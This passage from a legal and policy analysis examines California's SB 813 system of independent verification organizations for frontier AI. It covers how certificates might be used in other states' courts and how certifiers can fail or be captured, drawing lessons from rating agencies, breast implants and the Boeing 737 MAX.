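The July version of the audit clause referred to standards the commission had published, which would have been easy to find. The enacted version refers to standards "identified under this chapter" without explaining how the agency should identify them, so a developer might argue that its audit qualifies if it followed any standard the agency considered while writing its criteria. The clause also does not require an IVO to perform the audit.

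These gaps may not matter much in practice. A California judge could already admit a relevant audit, and the clause mainly makes it harder for the other side to argue that a qualifying audit is irrelevant. A judge could presumably still exclude an audit that would mislead the jury. SB 813 therefore gives an audit about the weight that courts already give compliance with a voluntary standard.

AB 1405 may have more influence as preparation for compulsory audits. An early version of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but that requirement was dropped. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found in July 2026 that the state had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI despite many attempts. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing field barely existed and lacked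 professional standards. AB 1405 responds to that argument by requiring a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and barring unregistered people from performing covered audits after that date. If California later requires audits of frontier models, it should at least have a list of people who can do them.

### Verification bills elsewhere

Other states are considering their own versions. TechNet told the Assembly committee about an IVO proposal in Ohio, HB 628, and a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5. It warned that developers could face several sets of technically incompatible "best practices". That risk is smaller while the programs are voluntary, since a developer can ignore one that doesn't suit it. It would become serious if several states each gave legal protection only to developers that met that state's criteria.

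In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would let a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs and suspend those that break the rules. Each large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO twice a year, whereas SB 813 never requires a developer to hire one.

The federal IVO would assess whether the developer had complied with the Act and whether its safety framework, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Illinois does not require its auditors to assess adequacy. A favorable federal IVO report could therefore be stronger evidence of reasonable care than a clean Illinois audit, and a finding that the safeguards were inadequate would greatly help an injured plaintiff. The Center could also refer problems to the US attorney general.

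The Assembly committee's summary of the draft does not mention protection from tort suits in return for these audits. A compulsory system has less need for such protection because the law can penalize developers that refuse to take part. The argument for a liability shield is strongest when participation is voluntary, but by the time SB 813 passed, California had decided to seek volunteers without offering one.

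## How a certified standard could influence courts in other states

The liability shield removed from California's SB 813 would not have protected a developer from a suit governed by another state's law. Each state decides what reasonable care requires, so a California certificate has no special force in an Ohio court. A certified standard could still influence that court indirectly if an expert cited it, developers followed it nationwide, or an appellate court endorsed it. Other legislatures could also copy it, and insurers and customers could insist on it. Experience with medical guidelines and electrical codes suggests that a private standard gains most of its legal force when other states write it into their own law.

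### Why a safe harbor stops at the border

The Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to other states' laws and court judgments. This rule is strict for judgments, so if a California court orders a developer to pay a patient $3 million, an Ohio court must help her collect it. The rule is much looser for statutes, because a state with a real connection to a dispute can usually apply its own law.

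In *Pacific Employers Insurance v. Industrial Accident Commission* (1939), an employee of a Massachusetts company was injured while working temporarily in California. A Massachusetts statute limited him to that state's compensation system, but the US Supreme Court let California compensate him under its own law. A developer with a California safe harbor would be in a similar position to the employer if its model injured someone in Ohio.

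An Ohio court probably wouldn't apply California law, although it could. Ohio courts presume that the law of the place of injury governs unless another state has a more significant relationship to the case. In *Morgan v. Biro Manufacturing* (1984), a meat grinder made in Ohio injured a worker in Kentucky, and Ohio's highest court applied Kentucky law.

States could agree to recognize each other's certificates. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, compares this to the way states treat drivers' licenses. But states recognize out-of-state licenses because their own laws require it. A license also only permits someone to drive, and is not a defense for running a red light.

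The enacted text of SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces, directs California's agency to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements where practicable. A developer might therefore be able to reuse an Illinois audit in California, but California cannot make Illinois accept California audits.

### A California certificate in an Ohio trial

The quickest way to introduce the standard in another state's court is through expert testimony, because this requires no new law. Suppose that in 2029 a California IVO certifies a frontier model under criteria that require outside experts to test its hacking abilities for 500 hours after every major update. The developer later releases an update after only 100 hours of testing. Someone uses the updated model to shut down a hospital's computers in Columbus, Ohio, and a patient is hurt. She has $1 million in medical bills and lost earnings,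 and a jury values her pain and suffering at $2 million.

The patient sues for negligence, and the court applies Ohio law. (Ohio has a separate statute for product claims, but it defines a product as tangible property, so assume that it does not cover the model.)

The developer must first get the certificate admitted as evidence. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that it is true. The developer would therefore probably call someone from the IVO to testify about what the IVO examined, and the patient's lawyer could cross-examine that witness. SB 813 makes certain audits relevant evidence, but an Ohio judge would follow Ohio's rules of evidence.

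Each side could then use the same facts:

| Fact | The developer's argument | The patient's argument |
|---|---|---|
| The IVO certified the model | Independent experts approved its safeguards | They examined an earlier version, and the developer paid them |
| The criteria require 500 hours of testing | This is more than ordinary care, so 100 hours was reasonable | The developer had accepted that a longer test was practical |
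| Under SB 813, failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself | The shortened test does not prove negligence | The jury can still consider it with the other evidence |
| Ohio does not require certification | The developer volunteered for extra scrutiny | Ohio does require reasonable care |

The IVO's files might decide the case. The patient's lawyers could subpoena them in California, because Ohio and California have both adopted a uniform procedure for obtaining evidence across state lines. If the files show that testers found the earlier version's worst flaws only after 200 hours, they would help her prove that 100 hours was too little and that a full test would probably have found the problem in time.

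If the patient wins, Ohio law also limits her award. The state generally caps damages for pain and suffering at $350,000 for a plaintiff with losses like hers, unless the injury is catastrophic, such as the loss of a limb. With the cap, she would receive $1.35 million, compared with $3 million for the same injury in California.

If the developer had run the full test, the patient would need an expert to explain why a reasonable developer would have done more than the IVO required. She would also find it harder to win punitive damages.

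An expert's testimony has limited influence beyond the trial because the verdict binds only the parties. Competing standards can also weaken the testimony. Bovbjerg and Berenson observed in *The Value of Clinical Practice Guidelines as Malpractice "Safe Harbors"* (2012) that conflicting medical guidelines from many organizations made each one less persuasive. SB 813 could cause the same problem, because each applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The plaintiff's expert might cite a stricter IVO.

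### When developers follow the standard everywhere

A certified standard could also become industry custom, because a developer that sells the same model everywhere would normally run one set of tests for it. If all the major developers ran the 500-hour test, a plaintiff in any state could argue that a developer that skipped it had departed from custom.

A certified standard could become industry custom only if most developers sought certification and their IVOs required similar precautions. Neither is certain, because SB 813 offers developers little legal benefit and IVOs may require different tests. Outsiders may also struggle to find out what the developers do. An IVO's yearly report to the state only has to summarize its standards and methods, and the IVO may redact trade secrets and security details. A plaintiff in Ohio might therefore need testimony from several companies to prove that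 a custom exists.

Medicine offers some evidence of how much professionals change their behavior when the legal standard changes. Courts once compared doctors only with doctors in the same or similar communities, partly because rural doctors had less access to training and equipment. Most states later switched to a national standard. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used these changes as a natural experiment. He measured the gap between each state's use of various treatments and diagnostic procedures and the national rate, and compared how that gap changed in states that adopted the national standard and in states that did not.

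Frakes estimated that the gap between a state's treatment rates and the national rates shrank by 30% to 50% after the state adopted the national standard. Suppose doctors across the country performed an operation on 20% of eligible patients, while doctors in one state performed it on 30%. A change of this size would reduce the state's rate to between 25% and 27%.

In *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), Frakes and colleagues found a similar pattern in county data. Local surgery rates moved toward the national rate after states adopted national standards, and the effect was larger in rural counties.

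*Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* used hospital records to study the quality of care, since more uniform care is not necessarily better. It found evidence that treatment may improve when the law holds doctors to higher standards, but no evidence that treatment got worse when the law arguably held them to lower ones.

These studies are evidence that a legal standard can change what professionals do. They are weaker evidence that a California certificate would change what courts do elsewhere, because the doctors were responding to new law in their own states. The national standard also reflected what many doctors already did, whereas an IVO might ask for tests that no developer has tried. Frakes could compare many doctors across many states, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, whose reactions are much harder to predict from averages.

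### When an appellate court endorses the standard

A ruling by a state's highest court would carry more weight than a verdict. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), a case about a construction accident, New Jersey's highest court allowed an expert to support his opinion with published safety codes. Many courts had excluded such codes as hearsay. Courts in other states later cited the decision, and today they commonly admit private safety standards.

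*McComish* made it easier to use safety codes as evidence, but it did not make any code the legal standard. A ruling on AI would probably be similar. For example, Ohio's highest court might hold that jurors may consider an IVO's criteria if an expert explains them. Michigan courts could then adopt the same rule without deciding whether a specific criterion, such as 500 hours of testing, is enough.

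Even a modest ruling like this could take years, because most cases settle before appeal. If the American Law Institute's planned principles on AI address certification, judges might cite those sooner.

A court could go further and define reasonable care as meeting the IVO's criteria. This seems unlikely and might not be desirable. The IVO could replace its 500-hour test with a better one the following year, but lower courts would have to follow the old ruling until the high court changed it. Bovbjerg and Berenson thought medical safe harbors would need legislation, because they did not expect the country's many appellate courts to adopt such a rule on their own, let alone uniformly.

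### When other legislatures copy it

Writing a standard into law takes longer than citing it in court, but can give it much more force. For example, insurers, architects and the electrical industry drew up the first National Electrical Code in 1897, and the National Fire Protection Association, a private organization, has published the code since 1911. It covers details such as wire sizes and circuit breakers. State and local governments across the country have since made versions of it law, and lawyers routinely cite it in suits over fires and electric shocks.

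Courts in different states still give enacted codes different weight. In *Lamm v. Bissette Realty* (1990), North Carolina's highest court treated a violation of the state building code as negligence per se, but held that the owner was liable only if it knew or should have known of the violation. In *Chambers v. St. Mary's School* (1998), Ohio's highest court held that violating the state building code was only evidence of negligence. The court was reluctant to give rules written by an agency the same effect as a statute passed by elected legislators. If an Ohio agency adopted an IVO's criteria, violating them would probably also be only evidence of negligence.

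Updating the standard is another difficulty. The electrical code has a new edition every three years, but courts in several states have held that a legislature cannot adopt in advance editions that a private body has yet to write. States therefore have to approve new editions, and neighboring states may use different ones. These differences are tolerable for wiring, which changes slowly, but would be a serious problem for AI tests that need revising every few months.

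Electrical rules are also easier to apply than AI standards. An inspector can measure a wire, and engineers understand why a thin wire overheats, but experts may disagree about whether an AI model that passed a hacking test is safe.

Lawmakers have already tried a safe harbor for doctors similar to one for AI. In 1990 Maine asked four medical specialty societies to write guidelines that would protect doctors who followed them. According to Bovbjerg and Berenson, the societies took about three years and produced only a few guidelines, which were often vague and full of exceptions. The guidelines played a role in few legal disputes, and Maine repealed the law by the end of the decade. Three other states tried similar ideas on a smaller scale and also abandoned them.

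Better guidelines might not have made much difference to lawsuits. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims closed in Oregon from 2002 to 2009 to assess how each would have ended if the law had protected doctors who followed designated guidelines. The protection would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1% of claims, or about three.

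Kachalia and colleagues reviewed past cases, so they could not measure how doctors would have behaved under such a law. They suggest that its main benefit might be safer care, if the promise of protection persuaded more doctors to follow the guidelines. An AI safe harbor might similarly do more to prevent injuries than to prevent lawsuits, but only if developers found it attractive enough to change their behavior. The Oregon results suggest that the legal protection could be worth less than developers expect.

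Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* closely follows California's idea but offers developers more protection. It would give a developer whose model passed a licensed IVO's review a rebuttable presumption against liability for injuries and property damage. California dropped a similar presumption from SB 813. Ohio's attorney general would license the IVOs, so a certificate from a California IVO would probably not qualify unless Ohio had also licensed that IVO. If the presumption applied, the patient in Columbus could try to rebut it with her evidence about the shortened test.

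The bill received two hearings in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. But *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline. If the bill doesn't pass by then, supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next session.

Opposition from powerful groups could also stop other states from copying a standard. Bovbjerg and Berenson describe how a federal health agency nearly lost its funding after its guidelines threatened the usual practices of influential medical specialists. The agency survived but stopped issuing guidelines.

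Other legislatures may also wait to see what California does next. In November 2026 the state announced further steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California replaces its voluntary system with a mandatory one, states that copied SB 813 will have an outdated model.

### When insurers and customers require it

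Companies can spread a standard by refusing to do business with anyone who ignores it. Fire insurers helped finance the early work of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began testing electrical products in the 1890s. Many retailers and building inspectors now expect products to carry a mark from UL or a similar laboratory, even where no statute requires one.

At an Ohio hearing on HB 628, Fathom's representative, Lauren Wilson, compared IVOs to UL. According to Citizen Portal's summary, she expected public schools and buyers of health care to be among the first to prefer verified vendors. This is plausible, because a hospital can't easily examine a frontier model for itself. A large hospital chain could require certification in its contracts in every state where it operates.

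Hospital accreditation could have an even wider effect. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) discusses voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals test AI tools on their own patients' data and keep monitoring them. The Joint Commission has not yet made the guidance compulsory. If it did, hospitals would have little choice but to comply, because they need accreditation to bill public and private insurers. If it also required hospitals to buy only certified models, developers would face the same pressure in every state to have their models certified.

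A contract does not directly change what the developer owes an injured stranger. The patient in Columbus could not normally sue for breach of a contract between the hospital and the developer. But if most hospitals' contracts required the 500-hour test, she could use them as evidence that the test was practical and customary. She might also sue the hospital for choosing an uncertified model when other hospitals would not.

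Insurers could also encourage certification by charging certified developers lower premiums, but they would need to believe that certification reduces claims, and they have almost no data on this. Insurers that exclude AI from their policies have no reason to ask for a certificate. Customers have less influence when they lack alternatives. If only one model can do what a hospital needs, the hospital may buy it without a certificate.

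Logan Cullis of the American Consumer Institute warned Ohio lawmakers that voluntary verification could become mandatory in practice, according to Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance*. A startup that couldn't afford an IVO might then lose customers even if its model was safe. If nearly every developer were certified, certification would also be more influential in court, because a practice that nearly everyone follows is better evidence of custom.

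### Heightened care and the legal minimum

The Minnesota handout calls certification a "gold standard" and a sign that a developer has met a "heightened standard of care". Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a developer can fall short of a heightened standard without being negligent.

In an earlier example, a $20 million safeguard avoided $30 million of expected loss. A stronger version cost $15 million more but avoided only another $10 million. An IVO could reasonably require the stronger version for its certificate, perhaps because developers' customers will pay for extra safety. A developer that chose the $20 million version would not get the certificate, but it would have taken reasonable care.

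The criteria's value as evidence depends on how demanding they are. If they require much more than reasonable care, meeting them is strong evidence that a developer was careful, but failing one proves little. If they cover only the basics, failing one is strong evidence of carelessness, but a developer that meets them all may still have been careless. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have made this clearer by separating minimum standards from advanced ones. The final law doesn't make this distinction, so lawyers will have to argue about how demanding each IVO's criteria are.

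The legal minimum can also rise. Suppose automated testing cuts the cost of the stronger safeguard from $35 million to $25 million. It would then cost $5 million more than the basic version and still prevent $10 million more in expected loss. A reasonable developer would therefore adopt it, whether or not it wanted a certificate.

Courts may also consider resources when they decide what a small hospital should have done. Palmieri and colleagues report that 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had checked it for bias. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many could not afford everything the new guidance recommends. A frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on computing would find it much harder to argue that it could not afford a test.

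### Refusing to seek certification

A developer that never applies for a certificate has not violated SB 813, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes as a voluntary framework. Its decision not to apply could still come up at trial. If the patient in Columbus had sued an uncertified developer, her lawyer might have asked why it avoided outside scrutiny, and the answer could have helped either side.

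The developer might have good reasons for not getting certified. It may have run 600 hours of its own tests with qualified outsiders, believed that the available independent verification organizations (IVOs) were not competent, or worried that an IVO would fail to protect its secrets. It could also compare its missing certificate to the missing license in *Brown v. Shyne*, where the lack of a license did not show that the treatment itself was careless.

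The refusal would look much worse if the company's emails showed that executives expected to fail the hacking test and did not want a record of the failure. This would suggest that they knew about the danger. A developer that applied, failed and released the model anyway would be in an even worse position, because the IVO would have told it what was wrong.

Other developers' practices would also matter. If four of the five largest developers had certificates, the fifth would need a good explanation for not having one. The companies' own statements could also help the patient. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 813. A developer that had publicly supported such testing would have difficulty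 arguing in court that it was impractical.

The patient would also have to prove that the refusal caused her injury. If the IVO would only have reviewed the developer's paperwork, a certificate would not have prevented the attack. Her case is much stronger if the IVO would have run the 500-hour test, found the flaw and made the developer fix it. But then her main complaint is that the test was not run, and she could argue that without mentioning certification. A judge might prefer this, since jurors who hear that a model was "uncertified" may wrongly assume that the law required a certificate.

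## When the certifying body is wrong or captured

Private certifiers in finance, aviation and medicine have made disastrous mistakes, often under pressures that IVOs would share. Reformers have proposed safeguards, but several are untested and some do not exist yet. Courts disagree about whether the people a certifier was supposed to protect can sue it when it fails.

### Choosing the most lenient body

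Developers that can choose among certifying bodies may pick the least demanding one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which grade how likely bonds are to repay investors, competed for business by being lenient. Banks were bundling thousands of risky home loans into bonds and chose which agencies would rate them.

Internal emails show that staff at credit rating agencies knew their ratings would not hold but delayed tougher criteria to protect market share, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The agencies later cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings they had given mortgage bonds in 2006 and 2007 to junk. They were also more likely to downgrade complex mortgage securities that only one agency had rated, which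 suggests that some banks had shopped for a good rating.

Supporters of private certification think government oversight would prevent this. In *Private Governance*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Gillian Hadfield argues that the government required companies to get ratings but did not supervise the rating agencies, and gave them immunity from lawsuits over their ratings. Under her proposal, officials would compare certifiers' results and revoke the licenses of those that did badly. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) supports part of this argument. Raiter, who used to run S&P's mortgage ratings group, puts the lack of federal oversight first among the causes of the failure.

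Hadfield overstates the immunity. The agencies had strong legal defenses, including the argument that the First Amendment protects ratings as opinions. But S&P paid nearly $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. The possibility of such payments did not stop the agencies from inflating their ratings.

Oversight also requires officials who can tell a good certifier from a bad one. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem mathematically. Each certifier decides whether to invest in good testing, and AI companies see its choice before they decide whether to be careful. If the government pays every certifier the same, a certifier earns more by testing badly. Paying certifiers a bounty for each unsafe company they catch also fails, because good testing makes companies behave well, so a good certifier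 catches nobody and earns nothing. In the model, it works better to pay certifiers unless the government finds they missed something they should have caught.

That rule is sensible, but it works only if the government can discover what a certifier missed. The model also assumes fifty certifiers and fifty AI companies. With only two or three IVOs, a state might hesitate to close a bad one, especially if that ended the legal protection of every developer it had certified.

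### Depending on the developer's fees

Rating agencies once charged investors for their ratings. According to the think tank Demos, the agencies started charging the companies that issued the bonds after photocopiers made it easy for investors to get ratings without paying. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that fees reached $135,000 for a mortgage bond and $750,000 for a more complex security, and that an agency could lose this business by giving low ratings.

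An IVO might be under even more pressure because it would have so few clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimates very roughly that a moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer would cost $1 million or more. If an IVO had five clients each paying this much, refusing one of them a certificate could cost it a fifth of its income.

SB 813 bars payments that depend on the result of an assessment, but an IVO would still want its clients to come back. Andrew Freedman of Fathom suggests in the same podcast that the government check whether a certifier could refuse certificates and stay in business. This is a good test, but an IVO that works only for frontier developers would probably fail it.

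A stronger remedy is to have someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by regulators, but do not recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence about how well they work. Esther Duflo and other economists got encouraging results from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more honest, and the factories polluted less.

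This combination would probably help with AI too, although a model's safety is harder to recheck than smoke from a chimney. The combination may also be hard to enact. Congress reformed financial regulation in 2010, after the crisis, but Insurance Journal reported in 2011 that the law had done little about the rating agencies' conflict of interest.

### Using outdated criteria

A certifier can be honest and still use the wrong test. To rate securities built from many mortgage bonds, Moody's had to estimate how likely those bonds were to fail together. The federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's based its updated estimates on a period when house prices were rising and few borrowers were behind on their payments. Moody's also relied on its existing ratings of the bonds without examining the underlying home loans. An IVO could make a similar mistake by using a hacking test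 designed for chatbots to assess a model that can run hundreds of agents at once.

Private bodies can probably update their criteria faster than a legislature, but they may not want to. After a manager at Moody's developed a better method for these securities, the company took another year to apply it. A certifier that adopts a tougher test before its competitors do may lose clients.

SB 813 only partly addresses this. Under the text on GovBuddy, the state agency must regularly review its criteria for choosing IVOs, and it must consider failures to follow "appropriate standards" in its rules for suspending them. SB 813 does not set how often an IVO must update its tests. The Senate subcommittee recommended ranking rating agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would reward those that keep up. California could rank IVOs this way for common harms, such as bad medical advice, but catastrophes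 are too rare to show which IVO is best at preventing them.

### Seeing too little

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. For years it filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system under European law and inspected it repeatedly. But TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

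TÜV Rheinland could have compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to examine business records or make unannounced visits, though they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. European rules now require an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

AI auditors would need much more access than that. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly accept what the developer tells them. At the second, they gather their own evidence and can detect sloppy work, but could still miss a long-running deception like PIP's. At the third, they would catch most concealment through full access and years of continuous monitoring, but they cannot yet do this. The proposed safeguard is therefore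 right, but it is not available for the most serious cases.

Developers also control whether auditors get access to future models, which gives auditors a reason to soften their criticism. A law guaranteeing access would help, but national security concerns could weaken it. Leicht warns in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that the government might exempt strategically important models from private oversight, or require certifiers to meet expensive security standards. Requiring the standards is safer than exempting the models, but it would leave developers with fewer certifiers to choose from.

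### Certifying a model that has changed

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of airliner, but it lets some manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful and let it act at lower speeds, and a reading from a single sensor could activate it.

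Key FAA officials did not know how much Boeing had changed the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's pilot training group about the change, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. House investigators also found a 2016 survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf reported possible undue pressure.

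IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's employees, since SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an IVO is free of the developer's control. But an IVO could just as easily approve one version of a model and not learn about an important change to it. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", under which a certificate names the model version and safety settings it covers and lapses automatically after a significant change. In the earlier example, the certificate would have lapsed when the developer released its update, and the developer would have regained it only after the full 500-hour hacking test.

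Live certification would work well for major releases but less well for a series of small changes, because experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to require a new audit. If the developer decides, the certifier is in much the same position as the FAA. Automated monitoring could detect some changes that the developer does not report.

The FAA at least had some engineers of its own who could investigate after the crashes. In 2020 Congress responded to the crashes by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it, which would have been much harder if the agency had no expertise in aircraft. Leicht worries that a government that leaves AI oversight to private bodies will not build or maintain its own expertise in AI.

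### When an injured person can sue the certifier

People injured by a certifier's mistakes usually have no contract with it, so they must rely on tort law. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that *Good Housekeeping* magazine had endorsed with its seal, then slipped on a vinyl floor while wearing them and was hurt. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, told readers that it made sure the products it advertised were good. Hanberry alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

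A California appeals court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had presented itself as an independent expert and profited from the seal. But the court refused to apply strict liability, because Hearst would then have to pay even if the shoes were well designed and only one pair was faulty.

Hanberry had relied on the seal, but the patient hurt in the hospital attack may never have heard of the model's certificate. She would need a broader rule, such as Section 324A of the second Restatement of Torts. Under this rule, someone who performs a service for one person may owe reasonable care to others if the service is necessary for their protection. The patient would also have to show one of the following:

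- the IVO's carelessness increased the danger
- the IVO had taken over a duty that the developer owed her
- the developer, the hospital or the patient herself relied on the IVO's work

If the hospital bought the model because of its certificate, the plaintiff should be able to show reliance. A federal court applied similar reasoning in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), when it refused to dismiss a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of an extinguisher that exploded.

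Courts are more divided about organizations that write standards. In 1984 William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion in New Jersey. The American Association of Blood Banks, a trade association that set standards for its members and inspected them, had not recommended an available test that would have screened out some infected donors. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict that the association was 30% responsible. The court emphasized how much influence the association had over blood banks and how heavily the public relied on it.

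A California appeals court reached the opposite result in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), a case involving the same association and a child infected in the same year. The court held that the association owed the child no duty, partly because experts had disagreed about the test. In *Beasock v. Dioguardi Enterprises* (1985), a New York court rejected a claim against a trade association that set size standards for tires and rims, because the association did not control the manufacturers.

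An IVO in California would therefore be easier to sue for applying its criteria carelessly than for choosing weak ones. The patient would have a good argument if the IVO promised a 500-hour test and ran it for only 100 hours, but a weaker one if the IVO had decided that 100 hours was enough and other experts agreed. SB 813 does not address suits against IVOs, so a court would have to rely on these older cases.

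Suing the government for choosing a bad certifier would be harder still. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the federal government was immune from claims that the FAA had been negligent in certifying aircraft. Many states have similar protections.

### Careful certifiers or no certifiers

Suppose a flaw would cause $10 million in injuries, and spending an extra $150,000 on a more thorough audit would lower the chance that an IVO misses it from 5% to 2%. The extra work would prevent $300,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. An IVO that nobody can sue saves $150,000 by skipping the extra work, but one that must pay for the harm its carelessness causes would do it, because skipping it would add $300,000 in expected damages.

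But courts may sometimes blame a careful IVO, especially since jurors will know it missed something. In this example, a 2% chance of a $10 million injury remains after the thorough audit. If the IVO expects to lose half of those cases, its expected liability is $100,000 per audit. It would have to raise its price or, if its profit was smaller than that, stop offering audits. Its exposure would be far larger for a model that might cause a catastrophe.

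Some organizations have been unable to pay damages. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington appeals court upheld a verdict against the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, after a teenager was paralyzed diving into a pool. The association had kept its standard for pools and diving boards despite evidence that some divers could hit the bottom. Its share of the damages was $6.6 million, and it filed for bankruptcy.

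This verdict punished a real failure, but small nonprofits that read about it might reasonably decide not to certify frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, so losing even one good organization would matter. A legislature could cap an IVO's liability for ordinary carelessness and require it to carry insurance up to the cap. It should not let the developer reimburse the IVO for damages, because the IVO would then have less reason to be careful and more reason to please its client.

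Suits against certifiers matter most when the company that caused the harm cannot pay. The French breast implant maker PIP collapsed in 2010, so many of the women with its implants sued TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality system. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim in 2017 but accepted in 2020 that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021, after some women had waited more than ten years, a Paris appeals court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

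### Trading liability for certification

Critics of a safe harbor worry about precautions that no certifier has thought to require. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that it would be historically unusual to protect AI companies that merely disclose information and submit to outside checks. They expect such protection to greatly weaken companies' incentives to do more than the rules expressly require. Hadfield replies that lawsuits come only after someone is hurt. Freedman adds that the main goal should be fewer injuries, so the law should reward developers that can prove they cause less harm.

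The earlier example of a $20 million safeguard illustrates their disagreement. The safeguard cuts a developer's expected harm from $50 million a year to $20 million. Suppose a certifier requires it but overlooks a second precaution that would cost $6 million and prevent another $10 million of expected harm.

| The developer's situation | What it buys | Precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
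|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, and it is sure that courts will punish carelessness | Both precautions | $26 million | $10 million | $36 million |
| A certificate that defeats every claim | Only the required safeguard | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| No certificate, and it sees a 50% chance that courts will punish carelessness | Neither precaution | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |

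Supporters are right that a shield can be better than lawsuits if developers discount the risk of being sued, but critics are right that it is worse if developers take that risk seriously. The totals understate the harm to victims under the shield, because victims would have to bear the remaining $20 million themselves. A compulsory audit with no shield would also make the developer buy the safeguard, and victims could still sue if the developer carelessly left out the second precaution.

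The 737 MAX case supports both sides. The FAA's approval did not protect Boeing from lawsuits, but the threat of lawsuits did not lead Boeing to install a safer system. A competent check before the first crash could have saved 346 lives. But liability did help the victims' families. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Under a safe harbor like Ball's, those families would first have had to prove that Boeing had been deceitful, reckless or grossly negligent.

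The record of the rating agencies partly supports the critics' fear of checklists. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that investors often relied on ratings instead of doing their own analysis. They had no legal shield, but they had less reason to look for problems once an apparent expert had approved the product. A developer with a certificate that defeats lawsuits would have even less reason to look. PIP is a reminder that victims could have nobody to sue if a shield covered the developer and courts refused to hold the certifier liable.

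These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they make certification look worse than it is. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash before January 2025. But the FAA had long experience with aircraft failures, while certifiers of frontier AI would assess new and poorly understood products for a few powerful clients. The rating agencies failed under similar conditions. It would be safer to start by treating certificates as evidence, as California does, and to consider stronger protection once certifiers have a record that outsiders can check.

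Even a generous liability shield might not persuade developers to seek certification when it matters most. Leicht points out that a company about to release a model it expects to transform the world may not care much about future lawsuits and could decline to be certified. A voluntary program can't prevent this, so a government that wants an independent check on such a model would have to require one before release. It would also need enough expertise of its own to know when to step in.
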